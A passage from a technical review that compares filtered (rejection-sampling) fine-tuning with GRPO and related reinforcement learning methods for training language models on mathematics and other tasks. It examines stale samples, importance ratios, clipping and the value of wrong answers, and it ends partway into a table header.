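Most of the room for improvement was on the hard problems. The starting model already solved 92% of the easy test problems, and every filtering and GRPO run in the main comparison solved between 92% and 97% of them. The starting model solved 29.0% of the hard test problems. After filtering, it solved between 23.3% and 29.7%, depending on the training set. After GRPO, it solved 40.7% with the easy set, 52.7% with the curated set and 58.0% with the mixed set. Hard test problems accounted for 85% of GRPO's total gain from training on the mixed set. Only 595 of the 7,961 responses that filtering kept from that set were for hard problems, although 34 of its 100 prompts were hard.

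The measured gap depends on how many attempts the model gets. The following figures are GRPO's leads in points, calculated by subtracting the filtering rows from the GRPO rows.

| Measure | Easy set | Mixed set | Curated set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One random sample | 16.6 | 22.7 | 25.1 |
| One greedy response | 8.4 | 9.2 | 10.9 |
| Best of 8 samples | 4.1 | 6.6 | 9.7 |
| Best of 64 samples | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

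With 64 attempts, the lead nearly disappears. The starting model nominally scores highest, at 98.0%, but with only a hundred problems, the difference between it and GRPO is within the noise. GRPO made the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but did not visibly enlarge the set of problems it can solve. On this task, someone who can easily sample and check many answers would gain little from either method, while someone who needs the first answer to be right would notice a large difference.

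### Rewards that ignore correctness

Reinforcement learning sometimes raises a model's score for reasons unrelated to the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, describes a case in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the effect on that model, but found that random rewards did little for a Llama model or made it worse. Qwen3-4B-Base is also a Qwen model, so one could reasonably ask whether GRPO's lead on the counting task has anything to do with counting correctly.

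Chaudhry ran two controls on the mixed set. The random reward gave each response 0 or 1 by coin flip, and the format reward favored any response that stated an explicit final answer within the length limit, right or wrong. With the same seed, the model trained with the reward for correct answers scored 78.7% on the test problems, compared with 63.7% for the format reward and 47.7% for the random reward. Both controls finished below the starting model. There was only one run of each, but the differences are large.

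The format control raised sampled accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than any version of filtering did. Filtering's gains of 9 to 12 points on that measure could therefore come largely from learning to finish and label an answer. The same could be true of transfer to GSM8K, where GRPO scored about 93%, filtering 91% to 92%, and the format control 93.2%.

### Three rounds instead of one

In a further experiment, Chaudhry gave filtering fresher data by splitting the budget of 14,016 responses on the curated prompts into three rounds. The first round sampled from the starting model, and each later round sampled from the model trained in the previous round. Test accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing 3.2 points (about 30%) of the 10.9-point gap.

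A gain of 3.2 points is not far above the variation between machines. However, the fraction of the gap closed is nearly the same for sampled accuracy, which rose by 7.3 points, or 29% of a 25.1-point gap. The iterated version also trained on more responses (7,828 against 6,653) and took more optimiser steps, so fresher samples may not explain the whole gain.

Those response counts allow a rough check on the theory of the ideal case, in which one round of filtering would bring the pass rate on the training prompts to 1. About 47% of the starting model's responses passed the filter. If the first round passed at that rate, about 60% of the responses in the later two rounds must have passed. The true pass rates are slightly higher, because the filter also removed duplicates. After one round of fine-tuning, then, the model still failed roughly four in ten attempts at the problems it had just trained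 on, so part of filtering's shortfall is present even without new problems to generalise to.

### What the comparison leaves tangled

The remaining 7.7 points could have several causes. GRPO learned from wrong responses and compared responses within each group. It refreshed its samples 300 times rather than three, used five times the learning rate and drew more responses in total. Chaudhry acknowledges not separating these factors.

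The filtering recipe was also basic. It kept every correct response, with no limit per prompt, so easy problems came to dominate the data. Chaudhry points out that capping the number of responses per prompt or balancing the sample might have narrowed the gap. The 27 tuning runs varied the learning rate and training time but not the way data was selected.

Any response that reached 4,352 tokens counted as wrong, which lowered GRPO's scores more because its responses were longer. With the mixed and curated sets, 8.7% and 7.6% of GRPO's test responses hit the limit, above the 5% at which Chaudhry's protocol flags a result. GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points even if every cut-off response from the filtered models had been right and every one from the GRPO models wrong. On the longer problems, 20% to 55% of GRPO's responses hit the limit, so those scores are inconclusive. Chaudhry later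 doubled the limit for the curated pair, and GRPO's lead grew to 15.0 points on the test set and 11.5 on the longer problems.

Only one of the three direct comparisons between GRPO and filtering was in the original plan, the one on the curated set. Chaudhry added the other two after seeing the test results, along with the iterated version and the analyses of length. The plan also called for equal sampling budgets in the curated comparison, but the actual budgets were unequal. The late additions are less of a concern because the planned comparison gave the largest gap and the added ones agree with it. A more serious limitation is that the result comes from one kind of problem, one model and at most a hundred training prompts.

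### Fresh samples from 860,000 problems

Xiong and colleagues compared GRPO with online filtering, which they call RAFT, on two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base and LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct. They trained on about 860,000 problems from the Numina-Math collection, which range from Chinese school exercises to olympiad questions. In each iteration, the current policy generated four responses to each of 1,024 problems, or 4,096 responses in all. By the fifth iteration, a run had used more responses than Chaudhry's runs did in total.

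Xiong and colleagues used each batch for more than one update, so even here the later updates used slightly stale samples. Plain RAFT does not correct for this. They added a variant, RAFT++, which still trains only on correct responses but applies GRPO's importance ratios and clipping to them. They tuned every method in the comparison, which also included PPO, REINFORCE without a baseline, and iterative DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

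The accuracy figures are averages over 16 random samples per problem and over three benchmarks: MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. They exclude the popular AIME competition because its results were too noisy. Reinforce-Rej in the table below is the paper's proposed variant of REINFORCE.

| Method | Learns from wrong responses | Qwen average (%) | Llama average (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
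| Starting model | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8 | – |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Yes | 56.4 | 28.5 |

GRPO beat plain RAFT by 4.0 points on Qwen and 2.5 on Llama, but it beat RAFT++, which adds importance ratios and clipping, by only 0.2 and 0.8. Most of plain RAFT's deficit on Qwen therefore came from reusing samples within a batch without these corrections rather than from discarding wrong answers. Clipping was essential, because adding importance ratios alone made the method worse than plain RAFT.

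The table doesn't report the spread across seeds, and a difference of 0.2 points is too small to rank two methods. RAFT++ was ahead on OlympiadBench with Qwen, 43.3% to 42.2%. It also beat PPO on both models, as well as REINFORCE, so access to wrong answers did not guarantee a better result.

The Llama column is easier to trust than the Qwen one, because Qwen may have seen the test problems in training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, can reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. If random rewards can produce nearly three quarters of the improvement that correct rewards do on that benchmark, the benchmark is poorly suited to comparing two sensible training methods. The gap is small on Llama too, though, where RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO.

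### A fast start and an early plateau

The lead changed during training, which the final averages don't show. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed sharply around iteration 100, and GRPO later overtook it. A comparison made early in training would have favored RAFT++, the filtering method.

Xiong and colleagues link the slowdown to entropy, which fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO on both models. RAFT++'s gains tapered off once its entropy settled at a low level. They suggest that the policy had stopped producing varied solutions, so new samples added little, and that wrong answers help GRPO by keeping its samples varied. RAFT++ also moved further from the starting model than GRPO in the same early period, as measured by KL divergence, which fits its quick start.

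To test whether lost variety was limiting rejection sampling, the researchers raised the upper clipping limit for RAFT++ on Llama from 1.2 to 1.28 and left the lower limit at 0.8. The upper limit matters most for rare tokens. With a limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 stops gaining from a batch once it reaches 0.012, while a token with probability 0.8 can climb to 0.96, so a tight limit favours wording that is already common. The looser limit kept entropy steadier, and this version of RAFT++ did better than the original late in training, still without using wrong answers. The result supports the explanation, but it comes from one change on one model.

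### Which wrong answers do harm

On Llama, plain REINFORCE scored 24.2%, lower than plain RAFT, although it learned from every response. Xiong and colleagues gave it a reward of 1 for correct responses and −1 for wrong ones. Apart from a factor of two, this is the same as using rewards of 1 and 0 with a fixed baseline of one half. In theory, a fixed baseline doesn't change the average update, so REINFORCE and RAFT should have moved the model in the same direction on average.

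The difference must come from finite samples, and the authors traced much of it to one kind of prompt. They removed different groups of prompts from REINFORCE's batches on Llama and watched the training reward:

- Dropping prompts whose four responses were all wrong raised the reward considerably.
- Dropping prompts whose responses were all correct did little.
- Dropping both kinds gave a slightly better reward and steadier entropy. This version is Reinforce-Rej, which finished level with GRPO on both models.
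- Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, on top of dropping both kinds, added almost nothing.

When all four sampled responses to a prompt are wrong, REINFORCE makes them less probable without reinforcing a better one. On a problem the model almost never solves, most of the lost probability will go to other wrong answers. Filtering and GRPO both avoid this because neither gets a gradient from such prompts.

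Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO outperforms REINFORCE mainly because it leaves out all-wrong prompts. But when they subtracted the average reward of each prompt's responses, which also stops all-wrong prompts from contributing, the reward did not improve and the model drifted further from its starting point. The claim that all-wrong prompts harm plain REINFORCE still looks well supported, but leaving them out probably doesn't fully explain GRPO's success.

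### Why the two results are compatible

Chaudhry's headline gaps use greedy decoding and Xiong and colleagues' use random samples, which makes the contrast between their results look smaller than it is. The last row of the table below uses random samples for both and gives the fraction of GRPO's gain over the starting model that filtering also achieved.

| | Chaudhry | Xiong and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
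| Training problems | 73 or 100 | About 860,000 |
| New samples for filtering | Once, or three times in the iterated version | Every iteration |
| Methods tuned | Filtering only | All |
| Task | Synthetic counting problems | School and competition mathematics |
| Filtering's share of GRPO's gain in sampled accuracy | 26% to 40%; 47% when iterated | 84% to 88% for RAFT; 95% to 99% for RAFT++ |

These results are compatible, as Chaudhry also argues, because the experiments tested different things under the same name. The supply of problems may matter as much as the age of the samples. In 100 iterations, a run on Numina-Math uses about 102,000 problems, less than an eighth of the collection, so it need not repeat any. Chaudhry's filtered model was trained on an average of 84 correct responses for each solvable problem in the mixed set, and each response was used four times. GRPO also reused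 the same hundred problems, about 24 times each, but with new responses each time.

Chaudhry's tuning favoured filtering, so the difference in tuning cannot explain the wider gap. The difference in tasks might explain part of it. Every method in Xiong and colleagues' study raised Qwen's MATH-500 score from 41.3% to between 76% and 82%, which suggests that almost any reasonable training would produce a large gain there. The counting task offered no such easy gain in greedy accuracy. A format reward alone lowered that accuracy, and most of what was left to learn was in hard problems.

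We can't tell from these two studies how much each factor contributes. The most helpful experiment would be filtering on the same hundred problems with new samples at every step, but Chaudhry didn't have the computing time to run it.

### Fresh samples on other tasks

The gap can stay large even when rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses fresh samples. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained models to judge code without running it, by picking the one fully correct program from a list of two to five. Its version of RAFT sampled from the current policy and made as many updates as GRPO, but trailed it by about 12.6 points on average at each of three model sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. At the smallest size, RAFT scored 32.3%, barely above the 32.1% expected from guessing, while GRPO scored 44.4%. At the larger sizes, RAFT's training reward levelled off or fell during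 training.

GRPO's advantage was smaller on harder problems, the reverse of Chaudhry's pattern. When the wrong programs passed at least 70% of their tests, and so closely resembled the right one, the 14-billion-parameter RAFT model scored 65.2% and the GRPO model of the same size scored 66.8%.

Samineni and colleagues, who also used fresh samples, got mixed results even with a single model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored slightly lower on GSM8K when trained only on correct responses than when trained with GRPO. On MATH-500, which is harder and was not used in training, the model trained on correct responses scored 48.6%, while the GRPO model scored 34.0%, below the original model's 40.8%.

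The gap in web browsing is intermediate in size. *AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to operate websites from screenshots and tested them on 1,167 tasks from sites absent from the training data. RAFT++ reached 39.3% on the first model, against 45.4% for a variant of GRPO, and 40.5% on the second, against 44.4%. The training samples were at most about two updates old. On the first model, entropy fell from 0.057 to 0.010 under RAFT++ but settled near 0.025 under GRPO, a similar pattern to the one in mathematics.

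Bai and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to RAFT++ not training on wrong answers, but acknowledge that they did not isolate that factor. Their GRPO variant also gave long attempts more weight than RAFT++ did, but this probably had little effect on the success rate, which barely changed when they varied the weighting within GRPO. The learning rate may matter more. When they halved it for RAFT++, training reward peaked higher but success on the unseen websites dropped markedly, a sign that the model was overfitting to its own successful runs. Because they ran each setting only once, some of the four-to-six-point gap may reflect how well each method happened to suit its settings.

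## Training on samples from an outdated model

Filtered fine-tuning and online reinforcement learning both produce more accurate models when the samples are fresh, so part of the gap between them comes from the age of the data. With old samples, filtered fine-tuning stays stable but improves the model less, while reinforcement learning can collapse, often because of the wrong answers in those samples.

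### Old samples and reused samples

A sample is stale if an earlier version of the model wrote it. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, measure staleness by counting updates. If version v of the policy wrote a token and the trainer is about to update version j, the token's lag is j − v. The lag of a response is the average over its T tokens:

$$\bar{k} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(j - v_t)$$

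They average because many systems now generate and train at the same time, so the policy can change partway through a long response. Lag builds up while the model writes the response and while the finished response waits in a queue.

Samples can be outdated in two ways. An earlier policy may have generated them, even if the trainer uses each one only once. Or the trainer may reuse the same samples for many updates, so that they are fresh at the first update and outdated by the last. Reuse also adds the risk that the model memorises the samples.

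Single-round filtering combines both forms. By the end of Chaudhry's filtering run on easy problems, the samples were almost 7,000 updates old and the model had trained on each of them several times, whereas GRPO always trained on samples from the current model.

### Why old samples should teach less

Training changes the policy, so the old samples the model learns from are no longer typical of what it writes.

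The old samples therefore misrepresent the mistakes the current model makes. In the bakery problem, responses 2 and 8 stop after the multiplication and forget to subtract the 17 unsold rolls. Suppose training fixes this error, but the model still sometimes writes 180 − 17 = 173. The old batch has two examples of the error the model no longer makes and only one of the error it still makes. The correct samples also go out of date, because if the model has since found a more reliable method, no old response uses it, and imitating those responses cannot reinforce it.

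Imitation also pulls the model back towards the old distribution. In the earlier three-response example, the starting model gave the correct responses A and B probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, and the wrong response C a probability of 0.60. Suppose these have since moved to 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, perhaps through training on similar problems. Training on the filtered old samples now changes A's logit by 0.30 − 0.40 × 0.90 = −0.06, B's by +0.08 and C's by −0.02. A step of size 1 lowers the pass rate from 0.950 to 0.948, even though every training example is correct. The update lowers A's probability because the current model produces A 90% of the time, while A makes up only 75% of the filtered data. Filtered fresh samples would have raised the logits of both correct responses and lowered C's.

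In the ideal case, this setback is temporary, because enough training on the old samples still leads to a perfect policy. The argument therefore holds only if real training stops well before that point, as it did in Chaudhry's experiment.

### What importance ratios can correct

Importance ratios let a trainer use old samples to estimate how well the current policy performs. Suppose the three probabilities change from 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60 to 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. The pass rate is now 0.70, but the average reward of the old samples is still 0.40. Multiplying each reward by its importance ratio corrects the estimate.

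| Response | Reward | Share of old samples | Importance ratio | Share × ratio × reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 / 0.30 = 1.67 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 / 0.10 = 2.00 | 0.20 |
| C | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.70, the current pass rate. The same ratios turn an average gradient over old samples into the current policy gradient. They cannot correct for a response missing from the old samples, because there is nothing to reweight.

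The correction is right on average, but it becomes very noisy for long responses because a response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. Suppose the old policy chose between two tokens with equal probability at every step, and the current policy chooses them with probabilities of 55% and 45%. Each token then has a ratio of 1.1 or 0.9. The ratio of the whole response still averages 1, but its variance is 1.01^T − 1, which grows exponentially with the length T.

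| Length in tokens | Standard deviation of the ratio | Median ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 145 | 0.007 |

A typical 1,000-token response counts for less than 1% of its normal weight, and the estimate depends on a few rare responses with very large weights. Reasoning models often write many thousands of tokens.

GRPO and similar methods avoid the product by giving each token its own ratio and clipping it. This reduces the noise, but the gradient is no longer exact. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li et al., 2026) proves that the error from using separate token ratios is at most proportional to e^D − 1, where D is the sum of the absolute logarithms of the token ratios. In the two-token example, D is about 10 for a response of 100 tokens, so the factor is about 23,000, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

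Even so, an imperfect correction can help. Li, Li and colleagues measured the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base on four mathematics benchmarks as 47.3% with no ratios, 48.1% with unclipped token ratios and 49.1% with GRPO's clipped ones. These differences are smaller than the gain of RAFT++ over plain RAFT, which also came from combining ratios with clipping.

### An early test of fresh samples

DeepSeek directly tested the effect of stale samples in the 2024 report that introduced GRPO. The researchers started with a 1.3-billion-parameter mathematics model, already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and trained it further with single-round filtering, online filtering and GRPO. Both kinds of filtering gave every correct response the same weight, so they differed only in whether the responses came from the starting model or the current one.

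The report plots accuracy on two benchmarks during training. The two kinds of filtering scored about the same at first, but online filtering later scored clearly higher. We would expect this if staleness was the cause, because the current model is almost identical to the starting model early in training, so it hardly matters which one generates the samples. The test also isolates staleness better than Chaudhry's iterated filtering, which recovered about 30% of GRPO's lead but also made more updates.

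GRPO did better than online filtering, but both methods used fresh samples, so staleness cannot explain the difference. Learning from wrong answers may not fully explain it, because GRPO also used a learned reward model that gave each response a graded score, while filtering used only whether the answer was right.

### Staleness within reinforcement learning

Newer experiments vary the age of the samples while keeping the training method the same. In *Prosperity Before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) stored each batch of responses and trained on it a fixed number of updates later. They used each response only once, which separates the effect of lag from that of reuse. Each sampling step supplied four updates, so even the "fresh" runs had a lag of up to three updates, and the stalest had 256 to 259. With GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, longer lags slowed learning and lowered accuracy.

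The table shows average accuracy in percent on eight mathematics benchmarks. M2PO is a method that Zheng and colleagues designed for old samples.

| Model | GRPO, fresh | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
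| Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

Staleness lowered GRPO's scores by 2.6 to 10.6 points, about 5 on average. These figures come from each run's best checkpoint on the same eight benchmarks, so they don't reflect any decline late in training.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the old samples were still informative and that clipping was wasting them. Without clipping, training on old samples at first went much better than with it, and sometimes as well as training on fresh samples, but then collapsed. On Qwen2.5-32B, GRPO clipped 1.22% of tokens with old samples and 0.05% with fresh ones. The clipped tokens were few, but they tended to be ones where the model was uncertain, including words such as "First", "Thus" and "verify" that begin or connect steps of reasoning. M2PO drops only the tokens with the most extreme ratios, until the average squared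 logarithm of the remaining ratios falls below 0.04. It clipped 0.06% of tokens on the same model.

These results weaken the claim that a model can learn little more from old samples, at least at a lag of 256 updates. They are less informative about single-round filtering, whose samples can be thousands of updates old. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, new responses kept entering the queue, so the data kept up with changes in the policy after a delay.

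M2PO did less well in a later comparison. Li, Ling and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B both synchronously, alternating between generation and training, and asynchronously, running the two at the same time, with samples typically a few updates old. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 41.1% with synchronous training and 36.3% with asynchronous training. Adding M2PO to asynchronous training raised it to 38.8%, recovering about half of the loss. On mathematics problems where the model could run code, asynchronous training lowered accuracy much more, from 45.1% to 29.2%, and M2PO recovered about 60% of the loss. Developers accept this loss because asynchronous training is faster. In a timing test on six GPUs, an asynchronous update took 26 seconds, compared with 97 for a synchronous one.

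In this study, a setting of eight updates lowered accuracy about as much as a setting of 256 did for Zheng and colleagues, so the number of updates is a poor guide to how harmful staleness will be. A large update can change the policy more than many small ones. Li, Ling and colleagues found the same when they discarded surplus responses from the queue. Discarding the oldest raised accuracy to 39.2%. When they also considered how much the policy's probabilities for the text had changed, accuracy reached 41.3%, the same as with synchronous training.

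Taking more updates per batch also lowers accuracy. Li, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and two of its variants, taking 4, 8 or 16 updates per batch of responses. With all three methods, accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions fell as the number of updates rose. Their own correction raised accuracy in every setting, but accuracy still fell with more updates. They describe the experiment as reusing responses, but also as taking several "mini-batch" updates per batch, which could mean that each update used a different part of the batch. The decline may therefore come from training on outdated responses, from training on the same responses repeatedly, or from both.

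In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on samples of varying staleness. With staler samples, entropy fell faster, GRPO clipped more tokens, and training became unstable and sometimes collapsed suddenly. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) also reports highly unstable rewards when GRPO trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter models on very stale samples.

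Xi and colleagues trace part of the problem to wrong answers. Tokens from wrong answers outnumbered those from correct ones and contributed more to the loss, partly because the model writes longer responses to problems it finds hard. To test this, they changed one clipping limit at a time. Raising the upper limit improved performance and slowed the fall in entropy, as it had with RAFT++. Loosening the lower limit, which lets training further reduce the probability of unlikely tokens in wrong answers, hurt performance and sped up the fall in entropy.

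Their method, BAPO, adjusts both limits at every update until correct answers supply at least 40% of the loss. On the two AIME competitions, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.7% with BAPO and 64.2% with GRPO, while a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 83.5% with BAPO and 81.7% with GRPO. Those are modest gains on 60 problems, but BAPO also beat GRPO on the MATH benchmark with a small Llama model, scoring 66.0% to GRPO's 58.4%.

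### Why old wrong answers are more dangerous

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* explains that training can lower the probability of an old wrong answer without a natural limit because the objective uses the logarithm of that probability, which can keep falling forever. The log-probability of an old correct answer can rise only to zero, which it reaches when the model always gives that answer.

In the three-response example, the objective for the old correct samples is 0.30 log π(A) + 0.10 log π(B). It starts at −0.59 and has a maximum of −0.22, reached when A and B have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The gradient is zero there, so learning stops. Now suppose the trainer also gives C a reward of −1, without an importance ratio. The table shows how strongly this penalty pushes down C's logit as C becomes rarer.

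| Current probability of C | Push from old samples | Push from fresh samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| 0.10 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| 0.01 | −0.59 | −0.01 |
| 0.001 | −0.60 | −0.001 |

The push away from C fades when the model trains on fresh samples, because it now rarely writes C. But C still makes up 60% of the old samples, so training on them makes the push grow even after the problem is solved.

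This would do no harm if C had its own logit, but in a real network all responses share the same parameters, and wrong answers have a lot in common with correct ones. Pushing down response 7 to the bakery problem without limit can damage the model's ability to do the multiplication that this response shares with correct ones, and eventually its ability to write sensible text.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* reports this kind of damage in Llama 3 8B. The starting model generated 16 responses to each GSM8K training question and was then trained on them for a single pass. With plain REINFORCE, which uses no importance ratios, the model improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs were malformed. PPO avoided the collapse but made little progress, because most of the data soon fell outside its clipping range.

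The paper's own method, TOPR, always gives correct answers full weight, as in filtered fine-tuning. It weights each wrong answer by its importance ratio, capped at 1, so the weight shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. In the table above, this reproduces the fresh-sample column exactly. TOPR kept improving on the same old data and ended well above training on correct answers alone, which was also stable. Both methods used samples from the starting model, so the age of the data cannot explain the difference between them.

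Zheng and colleagues tested TOPR and four other methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with samples 256 updates old, and only GSPO trained stably. Limiting the effect of old wrong answers may not be enough when the ratios are noisy. Their GRPO runs without clipping also suggest this. Those runs kept the ratios, so a wrong token's weight shrank as its probability fell, but training still collapsed, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the variance of the ratios.

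Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, instead use a baseline to control how much weight wrong answers get. They train on old samples without importance ratios and give each response the advantage r − V, where r is its reward and V is an adjustable baseline. With rewards of 0 and 1, setting V to 0 is filtered fine-tuning, because wrong answers then have no weight. Raising V to the pass rate gives the usual balance between correct and wrong answers. They prove that the policy improves when V is no higher than the expected reward, and conclude that training on old samples should emphasise correct answers more than wrong ones. Filtering always meets that condition, which helps explain why it remains stable on data that would destabilise reinforcement learning.

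Lowering the baseline comes at a price. Subtracting a constant δ from a baseline of r̄, the average reward, splits the objective into two parts:

$$(r - \bar r + \delta)\log\pi_\theta = (r - \bar r)\log\pi_\theta + \delta\log\pi_\theta$$

The extra term rewards the model for imitating every old response, including the wrong ones. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both interpret the method this way. It stabilizes training by keeping the model close to the policy that generated the samples, which limits progress just as filtering does.

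The sources differ on how useful old wrong answers are for training. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* suggests that a model learns little from a different policy's failures, whereas TOPR got much of its improvement from them. Weighting may explain the difference. TOPR gives less weight to mistakes that the model no longer makes. Without importance ratios, these count as much as mistakes it still makes.

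### A strong result from a fixed dataset

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* that training on a fixed dataset can compete with online reinforcement learning, which suggests that old samples are not always a serious handicap. They sampled eight answers to each of 6,068 hard mathematics questions from a 32-billion-parameter model, then dropped the questions whose answers were all correct or all wrong, along with very long correct answers. This left 14,512 correct and 15,703 wrong answers. They then made 800 updates without sampling again, enough for about 3.4 passes through the data. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on AIME 2024 and from 84.2% to 85.6% on AIME 2025. Both final scores were higher than those of the other models they compared that started from the same Qwen2.5-32B base.

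This was not filtered fine-tuning, because the wrong answers had a reward of −1. The loss also avoids the danger of an endless push. It uses the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities rather than its logarithm:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i R_i\,\bar\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i), \qquad \bar\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{|y|} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)^{1/|y|}$$

Here R_i is the reward of answer y_i to question x_i, and |y| is the answer's length in tokens. The geometric mean cannot fall below zero, which limits what the model can gain by making a wrong answer less likely. The gradient of the geometric mean is the mean times the gradient of its logarithm, so a wrong answer loses weight as it becomes less probable, much as it does in TOPR, although Lu and colleagues use no importance ratios.

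Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, ran a similar experiment with a logarithmic loss. They trained code models on 8,321 existing solutions to 609 programming problems, both correct and incorrect. Performance improved at first, but models of every size and family collapsed when training went on too long. With one setting, the smallest model did best after four passes through the data and solved none of the test problems by the seventh. The comparison does not prove that the loss caused the different outcomes, because that run used a learning rate 30 times the peak rate of Lu and colleagues. Their smaller updates would have kept the mathematics model closer to its samples under any loss.

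Lu and colleagues also started from a very strong model. They had fine-tuned it on 666,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-0528, a much larger reasoning model, and it answered more than four in five AIME questions correctly before the final stage. Such a model can already write good solutions to many hard problems, so a single round of sampling provides plenty of useful data. Lu and colleagues say that the best examples in a fixed dataset limit what a model can learn from it, and they recommend the method for models that already perform well.

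The improvements amount to about one and a half problems on AIME 2024 and less than half a problem on AIME 2025. After training, the model's answers were also about 36% longer on AIME 2024 and 53% longer on AIME 2025, and most of its progress was on questions that need long reasoning. Lu and colleagues did not train the same starting model with GRPO, so fresh samples might have helped more. They also did not train it on only the 14,512 correct answers, which would have shown how much the wrong ones contributed.

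## Learning nothing from wrong answers

Fresh samples do not fully close the gap between filtered fine-tuning and online reinforcement learning. Another difference is that filtering discards wrong answers, which experiments on mathematics suggest are useful for training. Models usually end up more accurate when training penalises wrong answers as well as rewarding correct ones, and penalties alone sometimes work nearly as well as both together.

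This is puzzling because wrong answers are redundant in the ideal case. With fresh samples, both methods push the model in the same direction on average. But in practice each update is computed from a few sampled responses, and these updates differ a great deal between the methods.

### One draw at a time

The three-response example has two correct responses, A (probability 0.30) and B (0.10), and one wrong response, C (0.60). The table shows how a single draw changes the logits of A, B and C, in that order.

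| Response drawn | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only | Both, baseline of 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (30% of draws) | +0.70, −0.10, −0.60 | no change | +0.42, −0.06, −0.36 |
| B (10%) | −0.30, +0.90, −0.60 | no change | −0.18, +0.54, −0.36 |
| C (60%) | no change | +0.30, +0.10, −0.40 | +0.12, +0.04, −0.16 |
| Average | +0.18, +0.06, −0.24 | +0.18, +0.06, −0.24 | +0.18, +0.06, −0.24 |

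The averages are identical, but individual draws differ. Imitating A lowers the logit of B, although B is also correct. With a step size of 1, A's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.59 and B's falls from 0.10 to 0.088. (With a very small step, B's probability rises slightly because C's falls so much, but B still falls relative to A.) Penalising C with an advantage of −0.4 raises the probability of both correct answers, and B's goes from 0.10 to 0.109.

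Under filtering, B's logit rises in only 10% of draws and falls in 30%. With the baseline, it rises in 70%. The baseline also reduces the variance of the updates, summed over the three logits, from 0.29 to 0.07, so filtering needs about four times as many samples for an equally reliable step.

Filtering also keeps changing the model after it has solved a problem. Suppose the model now answers A 75% of the time, B 25% and C never. Every answer is correct, so the average update is zero. But each draw of A raises A's logit by 0.25 and lowers B's by the same amount, which cuts B from 25% to 17% at a step size of 1. A draw of B shifts probability back to B, but these draws become less frequent as B's probability falls. Over many updates, this random drift can leave one solution with nearly all the probability. GRPO avoids this drift because every advantage is zero when all the answers are correct.

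### Training on only one kind of answer

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested the two halves of the update separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, sampling eight responses to each of 1,024 problems per batch. In one run they trained only on the correct responses, a form of online filtering, and in another only on the wrong ones, making them less probable. Both runs used the raw rewards of +1 and −1 with no baseline, so apart from a division by response length, their expected updates on fresh samples point the same way, as in the table above.

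The results were quite different, especially with many attempts per problem. The figures are percentages, and the last row shows a method that learns from both correct and wrong answers but gives correct ones a tenth of the weight.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@8 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
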